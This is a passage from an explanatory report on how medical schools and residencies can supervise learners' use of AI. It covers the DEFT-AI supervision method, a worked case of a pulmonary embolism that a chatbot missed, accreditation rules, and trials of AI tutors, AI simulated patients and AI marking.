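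Few students and residents seem to have had guidance on using AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, a survey of 49 US students and residents, 92% did not know or were unsure of their medical school's AI policies, and 94% said the same of their health system's. *Large language model use in oral and maxillofacial surgery training* surveyed 81 residents. About half used language models at least monthly, and 97.5% had received no formal education or guidance on them during residency, although only six used them mainly for clinical work.

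These figures cover training and policy but don't show how often a supervisor knew that a learner had used AI on a particular patient. A department could find out with a one-question anonymous survey of learners: "The last time you used AI for a patient, did your supervisor know?"

### The DEFT-AI method

Abdulnour and colleagues propose a structured conversation for the moment when a supervisor realizes that AI has influenced a learner. They call this moment an "AI interaction." The tool has given a judgment that the user cannot fully retrace, so accepting it takes a leap of faith, and the supervisor's job is to make the learner stop before the leap. The method extends an older teaching framework called DEFT, and *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, goes through its steps:

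1. **Diagnosis, discussion and discourse.** The supervisor asks how the learner summed up the problem and arrived at the possible diagnoses. The next questions are about the AI: which tool the learner used, what they typed, how they tested the answer with follow-up prompts, and whether it supplemented their own thinking or replaced it.
2. **Evidence.** The learner gives the findings for and against each diagnosis and explains them from guidelines and knowledge of the disease. The supervisor also asks about the tool's limitations and what evidence supports using it for this purpose. The learner may have to present a case without AI, which exposes overreliance.
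3. **Feedback.** The learner says first what they missed, both in the medicine and in how they used the AI. The supervisor then responds to that.
4. **Teaching.** The supervisor teaches whatever the conversation showed to be weak, which could be the causes of breathlessness or how to write a prompt that doesn't suggest its own answer.
5. **AI recommendation.** The supervisor says how this learner should use AI next, anywhere from practice under supervision to independent use with self-monitoring.

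A summary for psychologists, also titled *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), adds that in the first step the learner should reason aloud before revealing what the AI said.

The fifth step depends on a distinction between two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" gives the AI defined tasks, such as summarizing notes, but keeps the diagnosis and treatment decisions. A "cyborg" works with the AI throughout a task, prompting it and correcting and refining its output. Abdulnour and colleagues recommend the centaur style for high-risk or uncertain tasks and the cyborg style for well-defined, low-risk ones. They want learners to be able to switch from one style to the other, or to working without AI.

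The centaur style also lets a supervisor assess the student's own work. But if a student and a chatbot have rewritten a diagnostic summary together six times, neither the attending nor the student can say whose idea the diagnosis was. The weakness of the distinction is that a learner has to know a task's risk before choosing a style. A beginner may mistake a dangerous case for a routine one and so choose the wrong style.

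*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* also points out that many supervisors know these tools less well than their students do. In *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, slides for training clinical teachers, Chang and Day (2025) describe a supervisor who sees a learner on his phone just before he presents a complicated patient, and who worries that the AI "knows" more than she does. They advise admitting that nobody is an expert yet and learning together. That is fair for the software, but the supervisor is still the expert on the patient, and she needs no technical knowledge to ask most DEFT-AI questions or to ask to see what the student typed.

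### What the evidence supports

The NEJM article is a review that proposes a method, so evidence for the method has to come from studies that did not test it directly. The feedback step has the strongest support because coaching worked at the Penda clinics, although the clinicians there were already qualified. Students are vulnerable to misleading AI explanations, which is a reason to make them defend their reasoning.

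However, the dermatology physicians who answered first still sometimes switched to the AI's wrong answer, and the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI still did worse when its advice was faulty. The Pakistan result is a reason to expect less from the teaching step, at least if it consists of general lessons about AI.

The supervisor also asks the learner how the AI reached its conclusion, and Abdulnour and colleagues suggest prompting the AI to "think out loud." But they also describe language models as unpredictable black boxes, so the learner's answer is likely to be a guess. Studies of AI explanations have had mixed results, which is a reason not to rely on the AI's own account either. It is more useful to ask the learner which finding in this patient would show that the AI is wrong.

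The practical objection to DEFT-AI is the time it takes. Five minutes on each of 12 patients adds up to an hour, although Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI* presents it as something a doctor can use on rounds tomorrow without help from the IT department. A reasonable compromise is to ask the first question ("What did you think before you looked?") every time and have the whole conversation once a day, on a case where the AI changed the learner's mind or where missing a diagnosis would be dangerous.

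A good trial would assign teams of residents to DEFT-AI or ordinary supervision, then give all of them new cases with errors planted in the AI's advice. It should also test them without AI, since a method that only made residents better at questioning chatbots would not address the larger worry about how well they reason on their own.

### Setting the terms of use

**Whether to reason first or start with AI.** *Generative AI in psychiatric education* recommends having learners justify including or excluding every item on an AI's list of diagnoses. This is a good exercise, but it can't reveal a diagnosis missing from the list. Learners need to write their own list first, including the most dangerous possibility, so they can compare it with the AI's. Starting with AI makes more sense when the learner has no useful first guess, such as with a rare genetic syndrome, or when the task is translation.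 In an emergency, whoever has the best information should speak up immediately and leave teaching for afterward.

Learners should always tell the supervisor when AI contributed to a presentation, because otherwise the supervisor cannot know what to check. This should take one sentence, such as "My differential was asthma and pneumonia, and the AI added heart failure." Whether to record AI use in the note is more debatable. Recording every lookup would fill charts with clutter that nobody reads, and some doctors will worry about how it would look in court. A workable rule is to record AI use when the AI wrote part of the note or changed the plan. None of this will work if students who disclose AI use get lower marks than students who hide it.

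A department could reasonably forbid students to use AI in their initial assessment of common problems, such as chest pain and breathlessness, until a supervisor has watched them handle a set number of cases without it. The ban needs an end point, or students will treat it as another rule that nobody takes seriously. It is also hard to enforce because students carry phones, so observing them directly matters more than how the ban is worded.

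Notes need their own rule because correcting an AI-written note is a different skill from writing one. *From authoring to editing* proposes teaching students to find invented facts, omissions and statements attributed to the wrong person, starting with simulated visits before they work on the wards. Students should probably still write some notes from scratch to practice the reasoning.

**Permission by level of entrustment.** A hospital can add AI use to the levels of supervision it already has for residents. The table below shows one way to do this.

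| Supervision the learner needs for this task | AI use allowed | What the supervisor checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, with the supervisor present | After the learner has given their own assessment | The learner's list, the prompt and the AI's answer, every time |
| Indirect, with the supervisor immediately available | After the learner has written an assessment, with a call if the AI disagrees about anything dangerous | Every such disagreement and a sample of other cases |
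| Oversight, with review after care | When the learner chooses | Occasional cases without AI |

Access to AI should not reduce the supervision a learner receives. A student who needs direct supervision to assess a breathless patient still needs it when using a chatbot, because the AI may lack information that the student failed to collect. A learner's skill with AI can also differ from their skill in medicine, so an excellent resident who accepts every AI suggestion needs closer supervision when using it. The tool also needs its own assessment. A reading list from the AAMC, the association of US medical schools, includes a framework by Gin and colleagues for applying entrustment to AI itself.

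The drawback is that supervisors change often, and a supervisor who met a resident two days ago cannot know how that resident reasons unaided. The department would have to record each resident's level, and the evidence for it, where the next supervisor can see them.

### Early use or holding back

Kimberly Lomis, who leads medical education innovations at the AMA, argues in its *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* that concerns about bias and deskilling are the reason to teach residents about AI openly. Ochsner's guide adds that if teachers do not model AI use, residents do it "badly — and privately." The survey figures support this argument, since students use AI even when their department says nothing about it. Early use can also be demanding if learners treat the AI as a "friendly adversary" and ask it to prove their thinking wrong, as The Hospitalist's *Curriculum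 and Educational Implications of AI* suggests.

Those who would delay learners' use of AI point out that a learner has to be able to challenge the AI before they can supervise it, a concern also raised in an AAMC article on AI and doctors' thinking. In AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, 70% of physicians were at least somewhat concerned about students and residents losing skills. That is only opinion. A better argument for delay is that a student who starts using chatbots six months late can catch up in weeks, while one who skips the early practice of working out a diagnosis may find it hard to recover.

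A student working without AI might miss something that the AI would have caught. To protect the patient, the resident or attending can run the AI while the student reasons unaided, and then show the student the result. This gives the patient a second opinion and still lets the student practice. During the first months on the wards, this seems the best arrangement for the first assessment, with students free to use AI for everything else. After that, permission to use AI for the first assessment should depend on what the learner has shown they can do, rather than on their year of training.

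### What the rules require

The AAMC's *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, last revised in July 2025, are nonbinding guidance. Under these principles, human judgment is essential in deciding when to use AI, learners and educators should receive appropriate disclosures, and learners should be able to explain the technology to patients. Other principles cover equal access, training for teachers, privacy, curriculum design across disciplines, and regular evaluation of the tools. According to a note at the end, ChatGPT wrote the first draft.

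The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits US programs that lead to the MD degree. Its *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026) contains standards that take effect on July 1, 2027. Element 7.2 requires schools to teach "the appropriate use of artificial intelligence" in diagnosis and patient management, and LCME's draft for the following year keeps the sentence on AI. Element 9.3 requires that students be appropriately supervised whenever they are involved in patient care and that their responsibility suit their level of training. Element 9.4 requires direct observation as part of assessment, which gives a school good grounds for watching students work without AI.

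The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits residencies, has proposed a revision of its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) that mentions AI twice. Programs would have to teach and assess residents' ethical conduct in using technology such as AI and their ability to use such technology in providing care. ACGME (2026) took comments until October 23, and the proposed effective date is July 1, 2028.

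The proposal's paragraphs on delegating authority to residents would require each program to have a policy on how it judges a resident's readiness for conditional independence, when residents must contact their supervisor, and when they need direct supervision. These paragraphs do not mention AI, but a program could put its AI rules in that policy now. For example, it could require residents to call their supervisor before following AI advice that they would not have reached alone and that could cause serious harm.

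France relies on general rules about delegation. Under its public health code, residents diagnose and treat patients by delegation and under the responsibility of the physician they report to. Kotzki and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which licensed professionals oversee students' daily work and validate important care and documentation. A supervisor who validates an AI-written note is therefore presumably responsible for it, even if the learner never mentioned using AI.

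### A breathless patient

A hypothetical case shows how the method works. A 46-year-old woman with asthma comes to the emergency department after two days of breathlessness. Her heart rate is 112, her blood oxygen is 91% and her chest X-ray is clear. She is wearing a plastic boot because she had surgery on a broken ankle three weeks ago.

The student types the patient's age, asthma, cough, breathlessness and clear X-ray into a chatbot, but leaves out her surgery because he thinks of it as a separate problem. The AI suggests an asthma attack, bronchitis, early pneumonia, heart failure and anxiety. It does not mention pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill quickly and is more likely after surgery. A current model would probably have included it if the student had mentioned the surgery.

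On a busy day with no procedure in place, the student tells the team that this is probably an asthma attack and that he also considered bronchitis, pneumonia, heart failure and anxiety. The list is impressive for a student in his second month. The resident agrees, the attending signs, and the patient goes home with an inhaler and steroids. All three have now signed a list that a chatbot produced from five facts, and none of them considered a clot.

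With DEFT-AI, the attending first asks the trainee what he thought before he looked at his phone. He says asthma or perhaps pneumonia. She asks what else could look like this and kill the patient today, and he suggests a heart attack. Then she asks to see what he typed and what he left out, and he mentions the boot.

At this point the attending stops teaching and goes to the patient. She hears hardly any wheezing, which counts against asthma. To choose the next test, she uses the Wells score, a standard estimate of how likely a clot is. Recent surgery and a heart rate above 100 add 1.5 points each. Another 3 points depend on whether the clinician thinks a clot is the most likely explanation. Someone who trusted the AI's list would withhold those points and get 3, which calls for a blood test first. The attending includes them and gets 6, and any score above 4 justifies going straight to a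 CT scan. The AI's omission could have lowered the score in this way, even though the score looks objective.

The scan shows a clot, and the patient starts treatment. The attending should tell the student that ordering the scan would have been right even if it had shown no clot. Otherwise, the student will learn to judge decisions by their outcomes.

That afternoon they finish the conversation. For the evidence step, he lists what had pointed away from asthma. In the feedback step, he says he stopped asking questions once he had five diagnoses because the list felt complete. The resident teaches him the risk factors for clots and has him enter the case again with the surgery included, still without the patient's name and in a tool the hospital has approved. She recommends that for his next ten breathless patients, he write his own list of diagnoses, including the most dangerous one, before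 using AI, and show her both the list and the prompt.

The signatures should record what each person did.

| Who signs | What they write | What they vouch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student | The history, including the surgery, and his first assessment | What he asked and found |
| Resident | Her own examination of the chest and legs | Her findings |
| Attending | Little wheezing, clot the most likely diagnosis, CT ordered | The diagnosis and the plan |

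The AI's list didn't contribute to the final plan, so under the disclosure rule above it doesn't need to appear in the note. If it had contributed, the student's entry should have said so, and the attending should have added that she saw the output. Medicare's billing rules already support this approach. They let a teaching physician verify a student's note instead of rewriting it, but the physician must personally perform or repeat the examination and the medical decision-making, and "Agree with above" does not show that she did either.

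## AI as tutor, simulated patient and examiner

A student who misses a blood clot in a simulated patient harms no one and can try again. Medical schools therefore have more freedom to use AI in simulations and exams than on the wards. Teachers still have to decide what the AI should teach, whether students have learned it, and who passes.

### Tutoring in simulated brain surgery

The most informative series of trials comes from a McGill University laboratory, where medical students remove a virtual brain tumor with a suction device in one hand and forceps in the other. They do several five-minute practice operations, then a longer, more realistic one without feedback to test whether the skill transfers. An AI scores their performance from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

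In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) randomized 70 students to an AI tutor, remote teaching by senior residents, or no feedback. On the realistic simulated operation, an AI scored the AI-tutored students about half a point higher than either other group. But experts who watched the videos without knowing how each student had trained gave the AI group 4.63 out of 7 and the residents' group 4.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tutor and the scoring AI both used the simulator's measurements, while the residents did not know which measurements counted toward the score.

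Remote teaching also put the residents at a disadvantage. In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024), instructors stood beside the students, and the AI tutor spoke while students operated. The AI group was ahead by the end of practice, but the groups did not differ significantly on the realistic operation. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a meta-analysis of four small studies, found low-certainty evidence of a slight advantage for AI tutoring in expert ratings.

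The third trial combined the two. In *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025) gave 87 students feedback whenever the AI detected an error, defined as a measurement that stayed more than one standard deviation from expert level for over a second. The groups differed in who delivered the spoken feedback and how it was worded.

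| Feedback after an AI alert | Students | First practice operation | Realistic operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's voice, fixed sentences | 30 | −0.58 | −0.35 |
| A resident reading the same sentences | 29 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| A resident using their own words | 28 | −0.55 | −0.14 |

The mixed arrangement probably worked because the AI and the resident each supplied something the other lacked. The simulator measures how hard an instrument presses, which an instructor can hardly judge by watching. But the AI had only six sentences to give students. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025) lists them in full. One was "Careful control of bleeding will improve your performance." A beginner would learn from this that something is wrong, but not how to fix it. A resident who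 got the same alert could look at the student's hands and explain how to reach the bleeding vessel.

In a commentary on the trial, *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman (2025) write that even having a human voice read the AI's script improved performance in the realistic operation. The difference between −0.32 and −0.35 is too small to support that. They also point out that some difficulty helps people retain what they learn. This may be relevant because students with personalized teaching reported more mental effort and frustration than the AI group.

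One resident taught the whole personalized group, so its results may reflect his skill as a teacher. The AI that triggered the feedback also scored the results, and every group's final score was still on the novice side of zero. The trial does not compare AI with ordinary teaching, because no group had an instructor working without the AI's alerts. A current model that could watch the operation and phrase its own advice might also do much better than six fixed sentences.

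*AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the 2022 trial, gives a better reason to keep surgeons involved. An algorithm had chosen four measurements to teach because they best separated experts from novices. Fifty-two other measurements also changed in the AI-tutored students but not in those without feedback. The tutored students damaged less healthy tissue, but they moved their dominant hand and removed tumor more slowly, which took them further from the surgeons' standard. Some of the 52 changes are probably due to chance, because the researchers tested 180 measurements without correcting for the number of tests. Slowness may be acceptable in a beginner for the sake of safety, but a surgeon should make that decision, and a school that recorded only the four taught measurements would not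 have noticed the slowing.

### Tutors that discuss a case

Language-model tutors can discuss a whole case, usually by asking questions and withholding the answer. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomized 100 medical students into two groups. One group interviewed an AI patient while an AI tutor offered hints, and the other worked through the same cases in written material that revealed the facts in stages. Both groups then interviewed an AI patient without a tutor.

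The tutored students scored 71.8% on this exam and the others 55.6%. The largest gains were in communication, and the tutored students were 31 percentage points more likely to express empathy. Diagnosis did not improve, and about 85% of each group got it right.

The tutor may account for little of the difference between the groups, because the comparison group had trained without an AI patient and so found the exam unfamiliar. The transcripts the team released contain only 115 tutor messages across 118 training interviews, about one each. Clinicians who read the transcripts thought that about a quarter of the students' messages warranted help, with a higher share late in the interview, when students had to turn facts into a diagnosis. A third group with the AI patient and no tutor would have shown how much the hints added.

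Nobody yet knows how long the gains from training with AI last. *Human-GenAI collaboration in clinical reasoning education* (Chen, Yang and Zhu, 2026) reviewed 28 studies. Twenty-four reported improvement on at least one measure of performance, mostly in the short term, but some of the more rigorous studies found that learners became more confident in wrong decisions. *Application of an AI-enhanced interactive virtual clinical reasoning training system* reports that orthodontic residents analyzed cases better after AI training than after small-group discussion, but it measured only immediate results. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes an AI tutor for groups, which 200 medical students tried, and calls for longer trials.

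A teacher can make sure the material suits the class. *CaseMaster* (2026), a study of a tool for practicing case presentations, found that the AI sometimes produced content beyond what students had learned. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, 25 second-year students often rated feedback most helpful when it came from an AI with the course's materials. A teacher can also lead the session. *Effectiveness and students’ perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education* describes a 90-minute class in Sri Lanka in which a tutor supplied ChatGPT prompts matched to the course's objectives and helped final-year students criticize ChatGPT's answers.

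### Playing the patient

Medical schools have long hired actors, called standardized patients, to play the same case for each student. A language model can play the patient instead, using a script with the patient's history, manner and rules about what to reveal. For each question, the model receives the script and the conversation so far and writes the next reply. *Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a second AI then compares the conversation with a checklist and a third writes feedback.

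AI patients commonly volunteer too much information. Developers train models to give full answers, so "What brings you in?" may produce the chest pain, the family history and the long flight together, and the student gets credit for questions they didn't ask. Good instructions largely prevent this. Experts who checked 2,350 replies from Yang's AI patient found that about 99% revealed an appropriate amount. Only 0.68% (about 16 replies across 207 interviews) had clear problems of any kind, so at most one interview in 13 contained one. *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*, a systematic review, also warns of invented facts. An invented medication, unlike an invented hobby, could change the right diagnosis.

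An AI patient can also be too consistent. Real patients forget dates, contradict what they told the nurse and answer a different question from the one they were asked. If the AI gives the same clear account every time, students don't practice sorting out a muddled one. Teachers can write this confusion into the script, but they may forget to.

Missing emotion is harder to fix. A text chat has no tears or long silences before an answer. In AI practice, He and colleagues gave communication only 20 of the 100 points because the system could not simulate nonverbal behavior well. They gave it 40 in the final exam, which used actors. They also worry that students who are rude to a chatbot may carry the habit to patients. A student may also learn to type a sympathetic sentence because the checklist rewards it. Yang and colleagues therefore say their results cannot show whether a real patient would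 feel heard.

The available evidence suggests that students learn basic history-taking about as well from AI patients as from actors. *Artificial intelligence–powered virtual standardized patients in teaching history-taking skills to medical students* (Dang, Luong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 67 Vietnamese students with no previous training. The AI group averaged 6.5 out of 10 in the clinical exam, and the actor group averaged 6.3. The researchers randomized four whole classes, so one unusually good or bad class could have hidden a difference.

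In the study by He, students used the AI patient in addition to their normal teaching, then took an exam with actors on cases they had not practiced. They scored 87.7, compared with 83.7 for similar students who had only the normal teaching. This is good evidence that skills practiced with a chatbot carry over to people, although the users were volunteers and may have been more motivated. Students who started with high scores seemed to gain about twice as much as the rest, so a school that introduces the AI patient and cuts teaching hours could leave its weakest students further behind.

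Actors who play patients are expensive, and Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* that actors cannot represent every kind of patient. Students could sensibly do their first twenty interviews with AI and work with actors when they practise giving bad news or calming an angry relative, and in the final exam.

### Marking students' work

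AI and faculty can give a class nearly the same marks overall and still disagree about individual students, or even rank them differently. When Yilmaz and colleagues compared the surgical AI's scores with the experts' average ratings, the correlation was only 0.22, where 1 would mean that both put the students in the same order. Good agreement can also be weak evidence that AI and faculty would fail the same students if nearly every student in the comparison did well, because few marks are then close to the pass mark.

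Suppose 200 students take an exam with a pass mark of 60, and the AI marks half of them four points too high and half four points too low.

| Correct mark | Students | AI passes | AI fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 56–59 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 60–63 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 64 or more | 160 | 160 | 0 |

The AI's average mark is exactly right because its errors cancel out, and its pass-or-fail decision is right for 90% of students. But half of the 20 students it fails should have passed and have to repeat a year because of its errors, while half of those who should have failed pass. Faculty would find all 20 wrong decisions if they re-marked every student the AI scored from 56 to 63. A real AI's errors vary in size, so a school has to set this band from the disagreements it observes between AI and faculty marks.

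Faculty marks are not always a reliable standard either. In the 2024 McGill trial, the two experts who rated the surgical videos agreed on exact scores barely more often than chance, although they ranked students somewhat alike. In Yang's study, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.58 to 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaging three experts' ratings raised it to at least 0.80. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* found much better agreement between human graders on short written answers, at 0.90 to 0.92 across 902 answers. An AI that reached 0.75 would therefore be clearly worse than a colleague at grading short answers, but perhaps no worse than a single examiner at judging an interview.

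It is therefore better to compare the AI with several examiners, as *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* does by using a consensus score. An AI may also mark the same work differently on another day. Schools should treat repeatability and agreement with experts as separate questions, as Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) do in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*.

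Ungraded written feedback needs less control. Kondo, Donkers and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Generated Versus Human Supervisor Feedback on Medical Students’ Clinical Clerkship Logs* that supervising physicians often lack time to write meaningful feedback, and that most comparisons of AI and human feedback come from classrooms or simulations. An AI can comment on the reasoning in a student's log, but it has not seen how the student treated the patient. *AI-Based Assessment Tools in Pharmacy Education* describes a randomized study in which AI made students' peer feedback more specific and complete, though students questioned its authenticity.

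### How much oversight does practice need?

Requiring a teacher to approve every reply would defeat the purpose of an AI tutor. No patient is at risk, and for many students the alternative is little practice and no feedback. A student who receives one bad hint will probably get better advice later from a textbook, a colleague or a teacher.

A wrong lesson can outlast the course and affect patients the student later treats. Suppose an AI tutor teaches 200 students that a clear chest X-ray rules out a clot in the lungs. If later teaching corrects 95% of them, ten doctors still believe it. If each sees 20 patients a year for whom it matters, the error affects 200 patients a year. This kind of mis-skilling is also hard to trace, because by then the doctors may not remember where they learned it.

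The first argument is right about individual replies and the second about anything the AI teaches a whole class. A school can let the tutor talk freely if a teacher has checked the cases, answers and marking rules it uses, and someone checks afterward for anything it taught wrongly.

### A procedure for the course director

1. Give every case a named teacher from that specialty, who checks the script, model answer and marking checklist before students use them. In *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records*, three full professors of surgery reviewed the AI-written cases. Few schools can spare three, but one specialist and one person who teaches that year's students can check both accuracy and level. For exam stations, colleagues can rate AI-written and teacher-written ones without knowing which is which, as Szychowiak, Wong-So and colleagues (2026),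 in *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations*, had assessors do.
2. Have colleagues play weak students. They should ask the patient one vague question to see how much it reveals, insist on a wrong diagnosis to see whether the tutor gives in, and submit the same answer five times to see whether the mark changes.
3. Before the AI's marks count, have at least two examiners independently mark past work that includes many failing and borderline performances. An ordinary class has too few of these to test the decisions that matter most.
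4. Tell students which decisions the AI makes and which remain with faculty. The table below is a reasonable starting point.
5. After each exam, re-mark a random sample of clear passes as well as all fails and borderline results. For the tutor, read a random sample of conversations, plus those in which a student abandoned a correct answer after a hint. A clean sample only limits how common errors could be, as it does in clinical monitoring.
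6. When someone finds a wrong lesson, use the logs to identify every student who received it, and correct it with all of them.
7. Some months later, test students without AI, using actors where communication matters. Include skills the AI did not teach, in case it has changed those too.

| Area | What the AI can do without approval | What faculty decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice interviews | Play the patient and give feedback | Which cases to use, and when a student is ready for real patients |
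| Surgical simulation | Measure errors and alert the instructor | How to correct them, and how much speed to give up for safety |
| Written answers | Give a first mark | The marking scheme, and every fail or borderline result |
| Clinical exams | Give a second mark for comparison | The official mark, and who passes |
| Professional conduct | Point out a passage for someone to read | Whether there is a problem and what to do about it |

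Yang and colleagues set a similar limit. They would let AI take over some repetitive practice and preliminary feedback, but not decide whether a learner is competent or may progress.

A student who appeals should get the transcript or recording, the checklist and the AI's reason for each lost point. An examiner who has not seen the AI's mark should then re-mark the work, because one who has seen it may simply agree with it. If the appeal reveals a faulty checklist item, the school should re-mark that item for the whole class. Appeals will rarely correct marks that are too high, because hardly any student will contest a pass they did not deserve.
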